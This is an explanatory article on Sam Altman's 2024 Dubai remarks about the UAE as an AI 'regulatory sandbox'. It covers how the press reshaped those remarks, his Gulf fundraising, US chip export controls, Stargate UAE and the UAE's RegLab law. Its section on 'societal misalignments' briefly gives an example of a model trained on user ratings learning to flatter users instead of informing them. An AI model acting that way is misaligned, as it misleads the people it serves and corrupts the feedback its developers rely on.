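# Sam Altman's 2024 remarks on the UAE as a "regulatory sandbox" for AI

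## What Altman said in Dubai and how it was reported

On 13 February 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit, a yearly gathering of heads of state, ministers and executives in Dubai. Omar Al Olama, the minister for artificial intelligence of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), interviewed him. The same day Bloomberg reported Altman as saying that the UAE could serve as the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI, a place to test the technology, and could later lead global rule-making. Other outlets repeated the story. Altman did use the phrase, but he was answering a hypothetical question about being the UAE's AI minister for a day, and less than two minutes later he asked to change his answer.

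Arab News' *AI tech is in TV equivalent of monochrome but future is 'bright'* (2024) put attendance at the summit at more than 4,000, with more than 25 heads of state. The organisers' listing, World Governments Summit's *Sam Altman* (2024), allotted Altman's session twenty minutes. Al Olama had more at stake than an ordinary interviewer. His official biography, UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, says the UAE made him the world's first AI minister in 2017 and lists him as vice chair of the summit and deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation. The foundation is a partner in the testing programme he brought up on stage. Al Olama also said he had met Altman in Los Angeles in 2016 or 2017 and again a few weeks before the summit.

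### The ordinary meaning of a regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets chosen firms test a product on real users for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. The term comes from British financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, set out its plan in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) for a "safe space" where firms could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences".

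One of the FCA's examples was automated investment advice. A firm would offer its algorithm to a limited number of customers, and human advisers would review each piece of advice before any transaction. The firm would learn how customers used the product and how its advice compared with a human's, with little risk to anyone's savings.

### An IAEA for AI, before Dubai

Altman's other idea in Dubai, which he had been promoting for most of a year, was an international agency to oversee superintelligence, meaning future AI far more capable than people. In May 2023 he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for it, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The new agency would have authority over any project above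 a set threshold of capability or of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that AI requires. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Weaker models would be outside its authority, with no licences or audits of this kind, and each country would decide for itself matters such as what an AI may say.

Two weeks later Altman took the proposal to Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, during a world tour. "I hope this place can play a real role in this," he told the audience, according to an Associated Press (AP) report that Euronews carried as *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). Andrew Jackson, an opening speaker who ran a company belonging to the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, said that the Emirati AI sector "will be central to AI regulation globally". The month before, Al Olama had called for a global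 coalition to police AI and had compared the oversight needed to the monitoring of states for nuclear arms, as Warner reported in *Sam Altman* (2023). So by the time of the summit, the idea that the UAE might help lead an international discussion of AI rules was eight months old, and Altman and Al Olama both already held it.

### The exchange

The fullest record of the session is a video by the Indian business channel ET Now, *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots* (2024), which is online with a machine-made transcript. Al Olama opened with a joke about wanting to raise $7 trillion, a dig at reports of Altman's fundraising for chips, and the transcript mixes up the speakers in the banter that followed. It credits Altman with a remark about "how audacious people can be", but Combs (2024), in *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did'*, attributes it to Al Olama, which fits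 the joke better. The transcript of the sandbox answer can be checked against *OpenAI's Altman reveals deepest AI fears, hopes to UAE audience* (van Zyl, 2024), which quotes nearly the same words at length.

About halfway through, Al Olama brought up *Freaky Friday*, a film in which two people swap bodies. He asked Altman to imagine that it was "Freaky Tuesday" and that Altman had become the UAE's AI minister, then asked what one regulatory decision he would make "for this country".

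Altman said he would want "more of a regulatory sandbox", in which people could try AI for themselves and work out what the world might look like. He acknowledged that Al Olama had already done some work in this direction. Altman would then see what made sense and what did not, and "write the regulation around that", because, he said, it is very hard to get "all of the regulatory ideas right in a vacuum". He thought it would be an interesting experiment if there were some contained way to "give people the future and let them experiment with it".

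Al Olama replied that the UAE already had a platform "called the RegLab that does that". RegLab, or the Regulations Lab, is a government programme for testing new technologies under temporary rules. He thought its one shortcoming was that "it hasn't proliferated yet to be truly global", and he suggested giving it a specific use case in AI instead of technology in general. In *Dubai*, a report for the Khaleej Times, Abdulla (2024) paraphrased the reply similarly but did not name RegLab.

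Altman then asked, "Can I change my answer?" No newspaper seems to have printed the question, but the replies before and after it leave little doubt that he was the speaker. He said a sandbox was a good thing to do, but with only one day as minister, it would be better to host a one-day conference where world leaders could brainstorm. He thought it was good that countries would try many regulatory approaches, one of which would be the UAE's sandbox, and he called it "awesome" that the country had one. But at some point, he said, the world would need "some sort of global system" for the most powerful AI, and he gave the IAEA as an example, as he had in 2023. He asked what auditing and safety measures people would want in place before anyone could deploy a superintelligence. He said the UAE was very well placed to be "a leader in the discussions" about that.

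"Consider it done," said Al Olama.

A minute or two later the minister moved on from the hypothetical and asked what an international plan of action would require. "I honestly don't think that is for OpenAI to say," Altman answered, adding that the company had contributed ideas and that the leaders of the world would have to come together. This answer is important context for the headlines. Altman was willing to answer as if he were the minister, and he clearly meant what he said about the IAEA, but he was not presenting the UAE with a plan.

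### How Altman's sandbox differs from the ordinary kind

In the British scheme, a firm applies with a particular product that the regulator's rules already cover. Tests are typically small and involve a limited number of consumers, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, and a firm that carries out a regulated activity still needs a restricted form of authorisation. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* explains that a test normally lasts around six months and ends with a written report, after which the firm can apply to have the restrictions lifted. In its 2015 plan, the FCA considered several ways of protecting customers, including an approach borrowed from clinical trials in which firms could test only on people who had given informed consent. It also noted that a promise not to take enforcement action would not affect a firm's liability to its customers.

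Altman talked about "people" experimenting, without mentioning firms, and they would try out "the future", which is much broader than a product. Regulators would have few rules to relax, because the rules would be written after the trial, based on its results. The trial he described would be used to decide what the law should be, whereas an FCA test is mostly used to decide whether one product can go to market.

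Altman said that the sandbox should be contained, but not how many people would take part, for how long, whether they would have to agree, who could stop it, or who would answer for the harm if something went "really wrong". It would be unfair to make much of these omissions, since he was improvising for about a minute in response to a question about a film. Still, he did not describe a specific design that anyone could adopt or reject.

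An earlier answer suggests what he had in mind. Asked about good uses of AI by governments, Altman recalled how American school districts had rushed to ban ChatGPT and later accepted it. He praised governments that "lean in", give officials and citizens the technology, and accept that everyone is still working out the rules. The sandbox looks like a policy based on the same attitude. It also suited his host, Al Olama, who at Davos the month before had urged officials to learn about AI before they regulated it, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister* (2024).

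Al Olama was partly right that RegLab already "does that". The government launched RegLab in January 2019, under a 2018 federal law that lets the UAE's Cabinet grant temporary licences for testing new technologies, including AI. According to the UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE*, officials and companies first hold workshops, the Cabinet approves licences, and the lab then assesses the results and recommends regulation. Dubai Future Foundation's *UAE Regulations Lab* describes pilot projects as a way to build the case for changing the rules. RegLab is closer to Altman's idea than the FCA's scheme is, because its trials are meant to lead to law. But the licences the UAE Government lists are ordinary ones, for self-driving vehicles, fractional bonds, an electric cargo aircraft, and tests of vertical take-off aircraft by the delivery company UPS. Each covers a bounded activity,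 and none resembles a population living with a general-purpose technology to find out what it does to them. Al Olama himself effectively admitted that RegLab did not yet fully do what Altman proposed when he suggested it take on a specific AI use case.

### How two answers became one headline

Bloomberg's version spread the most widely. Fortune republished it the same day under the title *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024). The article's opening sentence was a paraphrase except for the words "regulatory sandbox". Nearly every part of that sentence corresponds to something one of the two men said, but not always to something Altman said.

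| Phrase in Newman's opening sentence | Nearest words on stage | Speaker and context |
|---|---|---|
| "the world's" | not yet "truly global" | Al Olama, on RegLab |
| "regulatory sandbox" | "more of a regulatory sandbox" | Altman, as the UAE's minister for a day |
| "to test artificial intelligence technologies" | "let them experiment with it" | Altman, on people trying future technology |
| "and later" | "Can I change my answer?" | Altman, moving from the sandbox to the IAEA |
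| "spearhead global rules" | "a leader in the discussions" | Altman, on a body like the IAEA |
| "limiting their use" | auditing and safety measures before deployment | Altman, on the most powerful systems only |

The largest change in the reporting is to the scope of Altman's remarks. Al Olama had asked about a decision for one country, and he, not Altman, wished that the country's sandbox were global. When Altman returned to the sandbox, he described it as one of many national approaches and said this variety was good. He does not propose anywhere in the transcript that the UAE test AI on the world's behalf.

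The word "later" also turns two alternatives into two stages of a plan, in which the UAE first hosts the experiments and then draws on that experience to lead the rule-making. Altman offered the conference as a better use of his single day, and he did not say that the UAE's standing in global talks would depend on having run a sandbox. The sandbox was also for technology that ordinary people could try out, while the global body was for systems so powerful that he wanted them audited before release.

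Bloomberg's wording, that the UAE "could serve as" a sandbox, is a fair enough gloss. News stories have to be condensed, a minister who created a sandbox in the UAE would make the country into something like one, and Altman never withdrew the idea, which he still called a good thing to do. The story's omissions are harder to defend. Newman did not mention the minister-for-a-day question, RegLab or the change of answer. The main quotation also left out the words "write the regulation around that", which appear in both ET Now's transcript and van Zyl and which explain the purpose of the sandbox.

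Later reports made the claim stronger. Al Bawaba's *ChatGPT leader comments on UAE's AI future* (2024), which credited Bloomberg, said Altman was "describing" the UAE as a regulatory sandbox, rather than suggesting it might become one. The Bloomberg text also ran as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI CEO Altman says UAE could serve as an AI 'regulatory sandbox'*, with "for the world" added at the end of the headline. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's CEO suggests UAE as global AI regulatory sandbox* also called the sandbox global in its title. The Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024) more accurately reported the sandbox and the watchdog as two separate suggestions, but it too wrote of "the world's" sandbox. Two days after the session, Al Olama endorsed the idea in a Bloomberg interview, which the organisers reposted as World Governments Summit's *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing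 Ground* (2024). He said Altman believed the UAE could be a "hub for pragmatic regulation", a phrase that is also absent from the transcript.

Most of the Gulf press reported the remarks differently. Gokulan's (2024) Gulf News report, *WGS 2024*, led with the global oversight agency and did not mention a sandbox. Neither did Zawya, nor the AP report carried by Newsday (2024). Abdulla reversed the order of Altman's answers, opening with the conference as what he would do "first", and described the sandbox as a place for "AI developers to test limits", which would be a more conventional scheme than the one Altman had outlined. Van Zyl and Arab News correctly presented the sandbox as part of his answer to the minister-for-a-day question, although Arab News called it a "regulatory box". Readers of the local coverage would probably have concluded that Altman was repeating his 2023 Abu Dhabi message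 that the world needs an IAEA for AI and that the UAE could help to start the conversation.

### "Very subtle societal misalignments"

The other line that made headlines came some four minutes after the promise of a conference. The talk had moved on to poorer countries and open-source models when Al Olama asked Altman what kept him up at night about AI, and what got him going in the morning. Altman said that science fiction had imagined many ways for AI to go wrong, most of them comical. He was "not that interested in" killer robots walking down the street, and more interested in "very subtle societal misalignments", in which AI systems are in general use and, "through no particular ill intention, things just go horribly wrong". The AP's quotation in Newsday matches the transcript almost word for word, so the wording is about as reliable as any from the session.

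Altman did not mention regulation or the sandbox in that answer. He then said that people would have to work hard to mitigate the bad outcomes, but spent most of his time on the good ones. Several reports nevertheless gave a lack of regulation as the cause of the danger. In Fortune, Nagpaul's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'very subtle societal misalignments' with AI* (2024) attributed to Altman the view that the danger would arise "without adequate international regulations". Abdulla wrote that he worried about what would happen "if AI is not regulated". The Khaleej Times also ran the AP's story, as *Dubai* (2024), under a headline warning that AI could go horribly wrong "without regulation", but none of the quotations in the story include that condition.

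The reporters made this link by joining separate answers, much as Bloomberg did with the sandbox. The link has some basis. Earlier in the session, Altman had asked for safety measures before the release of a superintelligence and had said that governments should move from debate to an action plan within a few years. He may well think that good rules would make his bad dream less likely. ET Now's description of the video contains a smaller error. It says Altman called societal misalignments "more dangerous than" killer robots, but he had said only that they interested him more.

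The word "misalignment" can mislead because it has a technical meaning in AI research, where it describes a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend. For example, a model trained to earn high ratings from users might learn to flatter them instead of informing them. This fault lies in the system, so researchers can in principle look for it by testing the system alone. Altman was talking about society, where every model might do what its makers built it to do and the combined effect of millions of people relying on these models might still be very bad. His wording does not exclude the technical kind of failure, since a badly trained model involves no ill intention either, and he gave no example to clarify which he meant. The plainest reading is that by "societal misalignment" he meant serious, unintended harm from widely used AI systems.

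## Altman's search for Gulf money and the criticism it drew

Al Olama opened the Dubai session with a joke about raising $7 trillion, a figure that had been in the news for five days. By then Altman had been asking Gulf investors for money for at least three months, and he had approached the UAE government. Two years later an Abu Dhabi fund co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI, a Silicon Valley record.

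### The chip plans

The first detailed account appeared in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Ludlow and Vance (2023), in *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*, reported that he had spent the preceding weeks seeking money for a chip company code-named Tigris. The company would make specialised AI chips to compete with Nvidia, which dominates the market, and so reduce the cost of running ChatGPT. Altman had spoken to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Japanese investor SoftBank. He wanted tens of billions of dollars for Tigris and a separate consumer device.

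By January 2024 Altman was planning to manufacture chips as well. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) described a worldwide network of factories, each of which could cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon, Google and Microsoft generally design their own chips and pay other companies to make them, which is far cheaper. But Altman believed chips would run short towards the end of the decade unless the industry acted at once. His talks with G42 alone had focused on raising $8 billion to $10 billion.

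On 8 February, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had met senior UAE officials and that the project could cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Most later reports gave only the upper figure, including an agency summary in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI chief in talks to raise trillions for chips, AI initative* (2024). The summary said Altman had suggested that Middle Eastern investors could pay for dozens of factories, which TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, would build and run. The industry's trade association was forecasting worldwide chip sales of about $595 billion for 2024, so $7 trillion equalled nearly twelve years of sales at that rate. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only "productive discussions" about chips, energy and data centres, and said the company would keep the US government informed.

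The day before the Dubai session, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported the first objections to the plan. The investor Sam Lessin called it "showmanship". Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, warned that it would require an astronomical quantity of water and rare earth minerals. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of AI companies, asked why anyone should bet so much on language models so early. Altman replied on X that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks predicting failure.

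In March, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion,'" according to the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. When Fridman reminded him that he had also joked about raising the figure to $8 trillion, Altman replied that he makes jokes once "misinformation" is already circulating. The Journal had attributed the $7 trillion figure to people familiar with the project, as an estimate of what it might require, and had not claimed that Altman announced it. In the interview, he did not deny that the talks had happened or say what sum he had discussed in them.

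Altman explained why he wanted so much compute. Most people need only one phone, he said, so making ten times as many phone chips would not sell ten times as many phones. He argued that demand for compute depends much more on price. He would have an AI read his email all day if compute were very cheap, but might use it only to try to cure cancer if it were very expensive. On this view, there is no obvious point at which the world has enough chips, which makes an enormous investment easier to justify.

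A Washington Post investigation from later that spring, reprinted by the Sun Journal, counted at least four fundraising trips by Altman to the UAE. He was now trying to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for an infrastructure company known inside OpenAI as InfraCo, which might buy chips, land and power for very large data centres and serve customers besides OpenAI. All of these sums came from unnamed people and ranged from $8 billion to $7 trillion within about six months, for projects that kept changing, so none of them is a firm figure.

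### Why Washington's approval mattered

Emirati money was of limited use without American permission. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to several Middle Eastern countries, including the UAE, because it feared the chips would reach China. *Sam Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*, a TechSpot article by midian182, gives a short history of the controls. The Commerce Department administers them. According to the Post's sources, Altman was on a text-message thread with the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

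American officials worried about G42 in particular. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, and the company had many Chinese partners. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked Raimondo to consider sanctions on G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates, as Ludlow and colleagues reported. US officials had already told the Emiratis that they would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. But "we cannot afford to choose sides absolutely," Al Olama told the Post at Davos, a month before he interviewed Altman, though he said the UAE leaned towards the West on AI.

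The US government was also encouraging these partnerships. In June 2023 the White House had invited executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google to meet Sheikh Tahnoon, who told them that American ventures could displace Chinese suppliers in the region. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the administration obtained assurances that G42 would sell its Chinese holdings, remove Chinese equipment from its data centres and work to keep advanced technology from leaking to China.

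The experience of Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker with large G42 contracts, suggests the risks that Gulf ties carried for companies like OpenAI. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told the Post that the Commerce Department had given his staff the go-ahead before he first visited the UAE in 2023. Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026) reports that US regulators still flagged the G42 connection later as a possible security concern, delaying the company's stock-market listing until May 2026.

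The United States then loosened its export policy. President Biden's last export rule, issued in January 2025, would have put the UAE in a category with stricter limits on chips, but the Trump administration rescinded it before it was due to take effect in May. That month the United States agreed to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

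### MGX and OpenAI

In March 2024, a month after the Dubai session, Mubadala and G42 launched MGX, an AI investment company. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, explains that AI had come to need more capital than G42 could supply alone, and that MGX was aiming for a $100 billion portfolio. MGX has since invested in OpenAI repeatedly, as MENA TECH's *OpenAI boss targets the Gulf for a $50 billion funding round* (2026) and Semafor reported.

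| Date | Deal | OpenAI's valuation | Emirati role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Funding round | About $157 billion | MGX took part |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion sale of existing shares | $500 billion | MGX bought shares |
| March 2026 | $122 billion funding round | $852 billion | MGX co-led |
| October 2026 | Round of up to $30 billion, in negotiation | $1.25 trillion | UAE investors led, with Coatue |

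The 2025 purchase differed from the funding rounds because the money in such a sale goes to existing shareholders instead of the company.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI was in talks with MGX and the asset manager BlackRock about a new funding round (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). Emirati funds might together contribute up to $10 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资*). OpenAI was offering shares at a fixed valuation of $1.4 trillion that it had set itself, without having found a lead investor. It had also postponed its stock-market listing until at least 2027, saying that it wanted to concentrate on AI safety. Three weeks later, it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and UAE investors and the American firm Coatue were leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn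 as UAE and Coatue lead*). On 6 November, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI had raised $11 billion at the lower valuation.

Altman's own visits were less regular. He planned to go to Abu Dhabi in June 2026 to meet executives from Mubadala, G42, MGX and the state oil company ADNOC, but cancelled the trip. Semafor, which first reported the story, could not establish why. Possible reasons include regional tension over the war in Iran and OpenAI's disclosure, shortly before, of its first filing for a stock market listing.

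He did go in the autumn. On 2 November Abu Dhabi's crown prince received him and watched the signing of four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them. The emirate's government will use OpenAI's models to check permit applications, ADNOC will use them across its operations, and Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. The fourth, a five-year agreement, commits OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to promoting AI in Emirati government, business and education. Mubadala, which co-founded one of OpenAI's main investors, now also has an agreement to use OpenAI's models.

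### Stargate UAE and the Iran war

The largest physical result of the relationship is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi and OpenAI's first Stargate site outside the United States. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the site, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42's subsidiary Khazna is building Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. Reuters put its cost at $30 billion.

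On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and had come under attack.

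By September the UAE was revising its plans, six people told Reuters. The five gigawatts would probably be spread across the country instead of built on one campus of 26 square kilometres, with air defences and some buildings underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase was expected to continue with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review, which does not contradict the sources. State-backed companies had kept building through the war after taking measures to protect their workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية.

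Stargate UAE has no confirmed opening date. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the total, would come online "very soon". *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release carried by IT Business Net on 17 November, still described that capacity as "supposed to be live this year".

### Praising a prospective investor

The obvious objection to Altman's remarks in Dubai is that he had a conflict of interest. He wanted a great deal of money from the Emirati state, and he publicly told one of its ministers that the country would be well placed to lead global discussions about governing AI. Any resulting rules would apply to OpenAI, so the UAE might have ended up financing the company while helping to decide what it was allowed to do.

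Hardly anyone seems to have made this objection under their own name. Newman's Bloomberg story noted that the remarks came while Altman was fundraising, but did not allege a motive. Lessin, Luccioni and Marcus attacked the chip plan before the session took place. The AP's report, in Newsday, was critical of the UAE but mentioned neither the sandbox nor the fundraising. Later critics wrote about Gulf money and data centres but not about the sandbox. The case for a link between the remarks and the fundraising therefore rests mostly on their timing.

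Altman has a reasonable defence. His hopes for the UAE's role in global oversight dated from June 2023, several months before the chip fundraising that Ludlow and Vance described. He suggested the sandbox in answer to a hypothetical question, and said he preferred an international agency, which would have had power over OpenAI's own most advanced models. MGX also seems not to have needed flattery to invest in AI companies, since it has backed OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI as well.

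This defence works better against the charge that he was buying favour than against the charge that he had a conflict of interest. The 2023 precedent concerns the agency, not the sandbox, and OpenAI executives met Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House that same month, so the company's relationship with the UAE was already under way. More importantly, a conflict of interest does not depend on motive. Altman stood to gain from the UAE's goodwill, so his opinion of it as a home for AI governance deserves less weight than a disinterested person's.

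There is even more reason to discount what Altman has said since. At an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026, he called the UAE the most forward-looking country in the world on AI, according to *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ"أوبن إيه آي": الإمارات أكثر دول العالم تطلعاً للمستقبل* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم. Emirati investors were leading his company's latest funding round at the time.

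### China and American security

In *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jimmy Goodrich made the most detailed security case against the fundraising. One of his two objections was industrial. He argued that only three companies can make the most advanced processors and that they are already short of skilled staff, so a crash programme of new factories would drain talent from them and, if it succeeded, flood the market. He wanted Altman and others to invest in a joint chip factory in the United States instead.

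His second complaint was about China. He acknowledged that G42 had reduced some of its Chinese investments, but he was more worried that Chinese laboratories that cannot legally buy advanced chips might use them remotely in Gulf data centres. He pointed to a Saudi university that has powerful supercomputers and extensive research links with China, and to a visit by Chinese government researchers to an Abu Dhabi institute that had bought thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. Both examples show an opportunity for misuse, but neither is a documented case of it, and the stronger example, the Saudi university, is outside the UAE.

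The best reply is that American involvement gave Washington its leverage over the UAE. G42 agreed to give up Chinese equipment because it wanted American chips and investment. If the Americans had stayed away, Huawei would probably have kept the business. One Biden official described the approach to the Post as "trust but verify". Goodrich himself accepted that American companies should be able to compete in the region under proper controls. Whether anyone can verify that the controls work remains in dispute. An investor who arranged such deals told the Post that where chips end up is "not always something you can control".

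Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, raised the same problem about the May 2025 agreements. He said there was "no clarity" on how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from the Chinese Communist Party. Altman, whose company OpenAI was a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, defended the agreements in a reply on X to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. He called them "an extremely smart thing for you all to do" and said he was sorry that "naive people" were criticizing Sacks. His reply did not address how the chips would be secured.

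Goodrich was worried about who would use the computers. Because of the war, the UAE now also has to plan for missiles and drones, a danger he did not discuss.

### Surveillance and censorship

The AP raised human rights in its report on the day of the Dubai session. It called the UAE an autocratic federation where "speech remains tightly controlled", and said these controls restrict the accurate information that systems like ChatGPT depend on. It also noted that G42 had faced spying allegations over its ties to a phone app identified as spyware, and claims that it could have secretly collected Americans' genetic data for China. Altman and Al Olama did not discuss these issues on stage.

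El Mahdi El Mhamdi, an AI security researcher at the École Polytechnique in France, was blunter about Gulf deals in general. "Anyone seeing AI companies team up with dictatorships is right to be concerned," he told the Post. He cited Pegasus, spyware that the UAE and other governments have used to break into phones through messaging apps, and predicted that AI models and datasets, which American companies might supply, would become another way to deliver it. He did not accuse OpenAI of having helped anyone to spy.

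Altman once stepped back over this kind of concern. In 2018, after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, he suspended his role on an advisory board for Neom, the planned Saudi city, until the facts were known. Five years later he was discussing his chip venture with the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. One start-up founder told the Post that Silicon Valley had come to accept that foreign militaries would eventually get advanced AI, and that the American defence sector commits abuses of its own. Even if both points are true, supplying a government that spies on its critics can still do harm.

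A better reply is that OpenAI helps operate Stargate UAE and can refuse some uses of its models, a control it would not have if Abu Dhabi relied on Chinese or freely downloadable ones. The value of that control depends on whether OpenAI would enforce its rules against a government whose funds own part of the company. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), the announcement of the November 2026 agreements, leaves final decisions on permits to human officials and quotes Altman on a "shared commitment to safety", but does not mention surveillance.

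## What the UAE and Altman did about regulation afterwards

Al Olama took up the sandbox idea within two days. On 15 February 2024 he told Bloomberg that making the UAE a hub for AI regulation was "an opportunity I personally want to see happen" and "something we are going to push for", according to the text that the World Governments Summit reposted. Much of the interview was about China. G42 had said that week that it would scale back its presence there to appease Washington, and Al Olama called the UAE a "very strong partner" of the United States but would not rule out working with Chinese companies. He gave no programme, budget or date for the sandbox. He had told Altman "Consider it done" about the one-day conference, but he did not mention it in the interview.

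The UAE did not need a new law to keep his promise. It already had one that fits Altman's answer surprisingly well.

### How RegLab works

Article 1 of the UAE government's *Federal Decree Law No. (25) of 2018* lets the Cabinet grant an interim licence to any innovative project that uses AI or other "modern technologies of a future character", as long as no UAE legislation regulates it yet. The licence must be for preparing that legislation. In the meantime, the Cabinet may exempt the project from any federal law that stands in its way. Altman said in Dubai that he would let people experiment and then "write the regulation around that", which is close to what the decree had allowed since September 2018. But the exemption covers only federal law, and each of the seven emirates also makes its own laws.

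The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (14) of 2019* created RegLab, called the "Legislation Lab" in the English translation, and set out its licensing procedure. A person or company applying to the lab must show that the project is feasible and that they have the necessary expertise. They must also submit a study of the project's likely effects, including technical, social and legal ones, and a plan for managing its risks. If the lab approves the application, it sends the Cabinet a recommendation covering the time required, the views of the government bodies concerned and the federal laws from which the project needs an exemption. If the Cabinet also approves, the lab issues the licence.

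Unlike the British scheme, RegLab has no usual trial length. It decides how long each trial lasts and the grounds for ending it. The licensee must obey every law that the licence does not expressly set aside, and it alone is liable for harm to third parties, even after the licence ends. The lab can also demand guarantees for riskier projects. After a trial, the lab is supposed to propose permanent legislation, but the resolution sets no deadline for this and no standard that a trial must meet before its temporary rules become law.

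These provisions settle some questions Altman left open on stage, such as who could stop an experiment and who would answer for the damage. They are less suited to the experiment he described. Applicants have to identify the risks in advance, but societal misalignment, the danger he said kept him up at night, is unintended and perhaps unforeseen. Liability would also be hard to enforce if the harm came from millions of people relying on several companies' models, because few victims could trace their loss to one licensee. The resolution also does not require the consent of the people affected, although the lab may add conditions.

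RegLab's limited independence is another weakness. The lab is part of the Cabinet's General Secretariat, and it assesses applications, supervises trials and proposes the resulting laws. Its first listed duty is to strengthen the UAE's leading role in "future legislation", which gives it some reason to judge its own trials a success.

### From a trial to a law

Self-driving vehicles are the best AI-related example on RegLab's list, but little information about their licences is public. The UAE Government says only that it approved a temporary licence for testing them. UAE Legislation's *The UAE Regulations Lab Committee Discusses Various Aspects of Legislation* (2024) distinguishes a Level 2 project from a Level 5 project. On the car industry's scale, a Level 2 vehicle steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises, and a Level 5 vehicle needs no driver. Neither account names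 the licensees, reports the test results or identifies a permanent law that followed.

Dubai moved from testing autonomous vehicles to regulating their operation under its own rules. In 2019 the emirate adopted a resolution on test runs, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says was meant to protect the public and produce data before the vehicles became more common on the roads. Law No. 9 of 2023 then covered their operation, including licences, inspections, insurance and liability, under the supervision of Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority.

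So testing first and legislating later can work in the UAE. But it took about four years for one kind of machine, and Dubai's regulator knew from the start roughly which questions it had to settle, such as who insures the car. A regulator of general-purpose AI would not know in advance which questions to settle.

### What the UAE did after February 2024

The Cabinet gave RegLab a new governing committee in 2024. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, chairs it, and the executive director of the government's AI office is a member. The projects it reviewed that year were mostly familiar ones, such as the self-driving vehicles. UAE Legislation reported in October 2024 that the committee had also approved the lab's priorities, but did not describe them. Al Olama had suggested on stage eight months earlier that RegLab take on a specific AI use case, but the report mentioned neither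 one nor an AI programme.

It contained no sign of a new global role either. The UAE Government does say that RegLab aims to create projects that regulators "worldwide" can adopt. That would mean exporting Emirati rules, whereas the headlines described testing AI in the UAE on the world's behalf.

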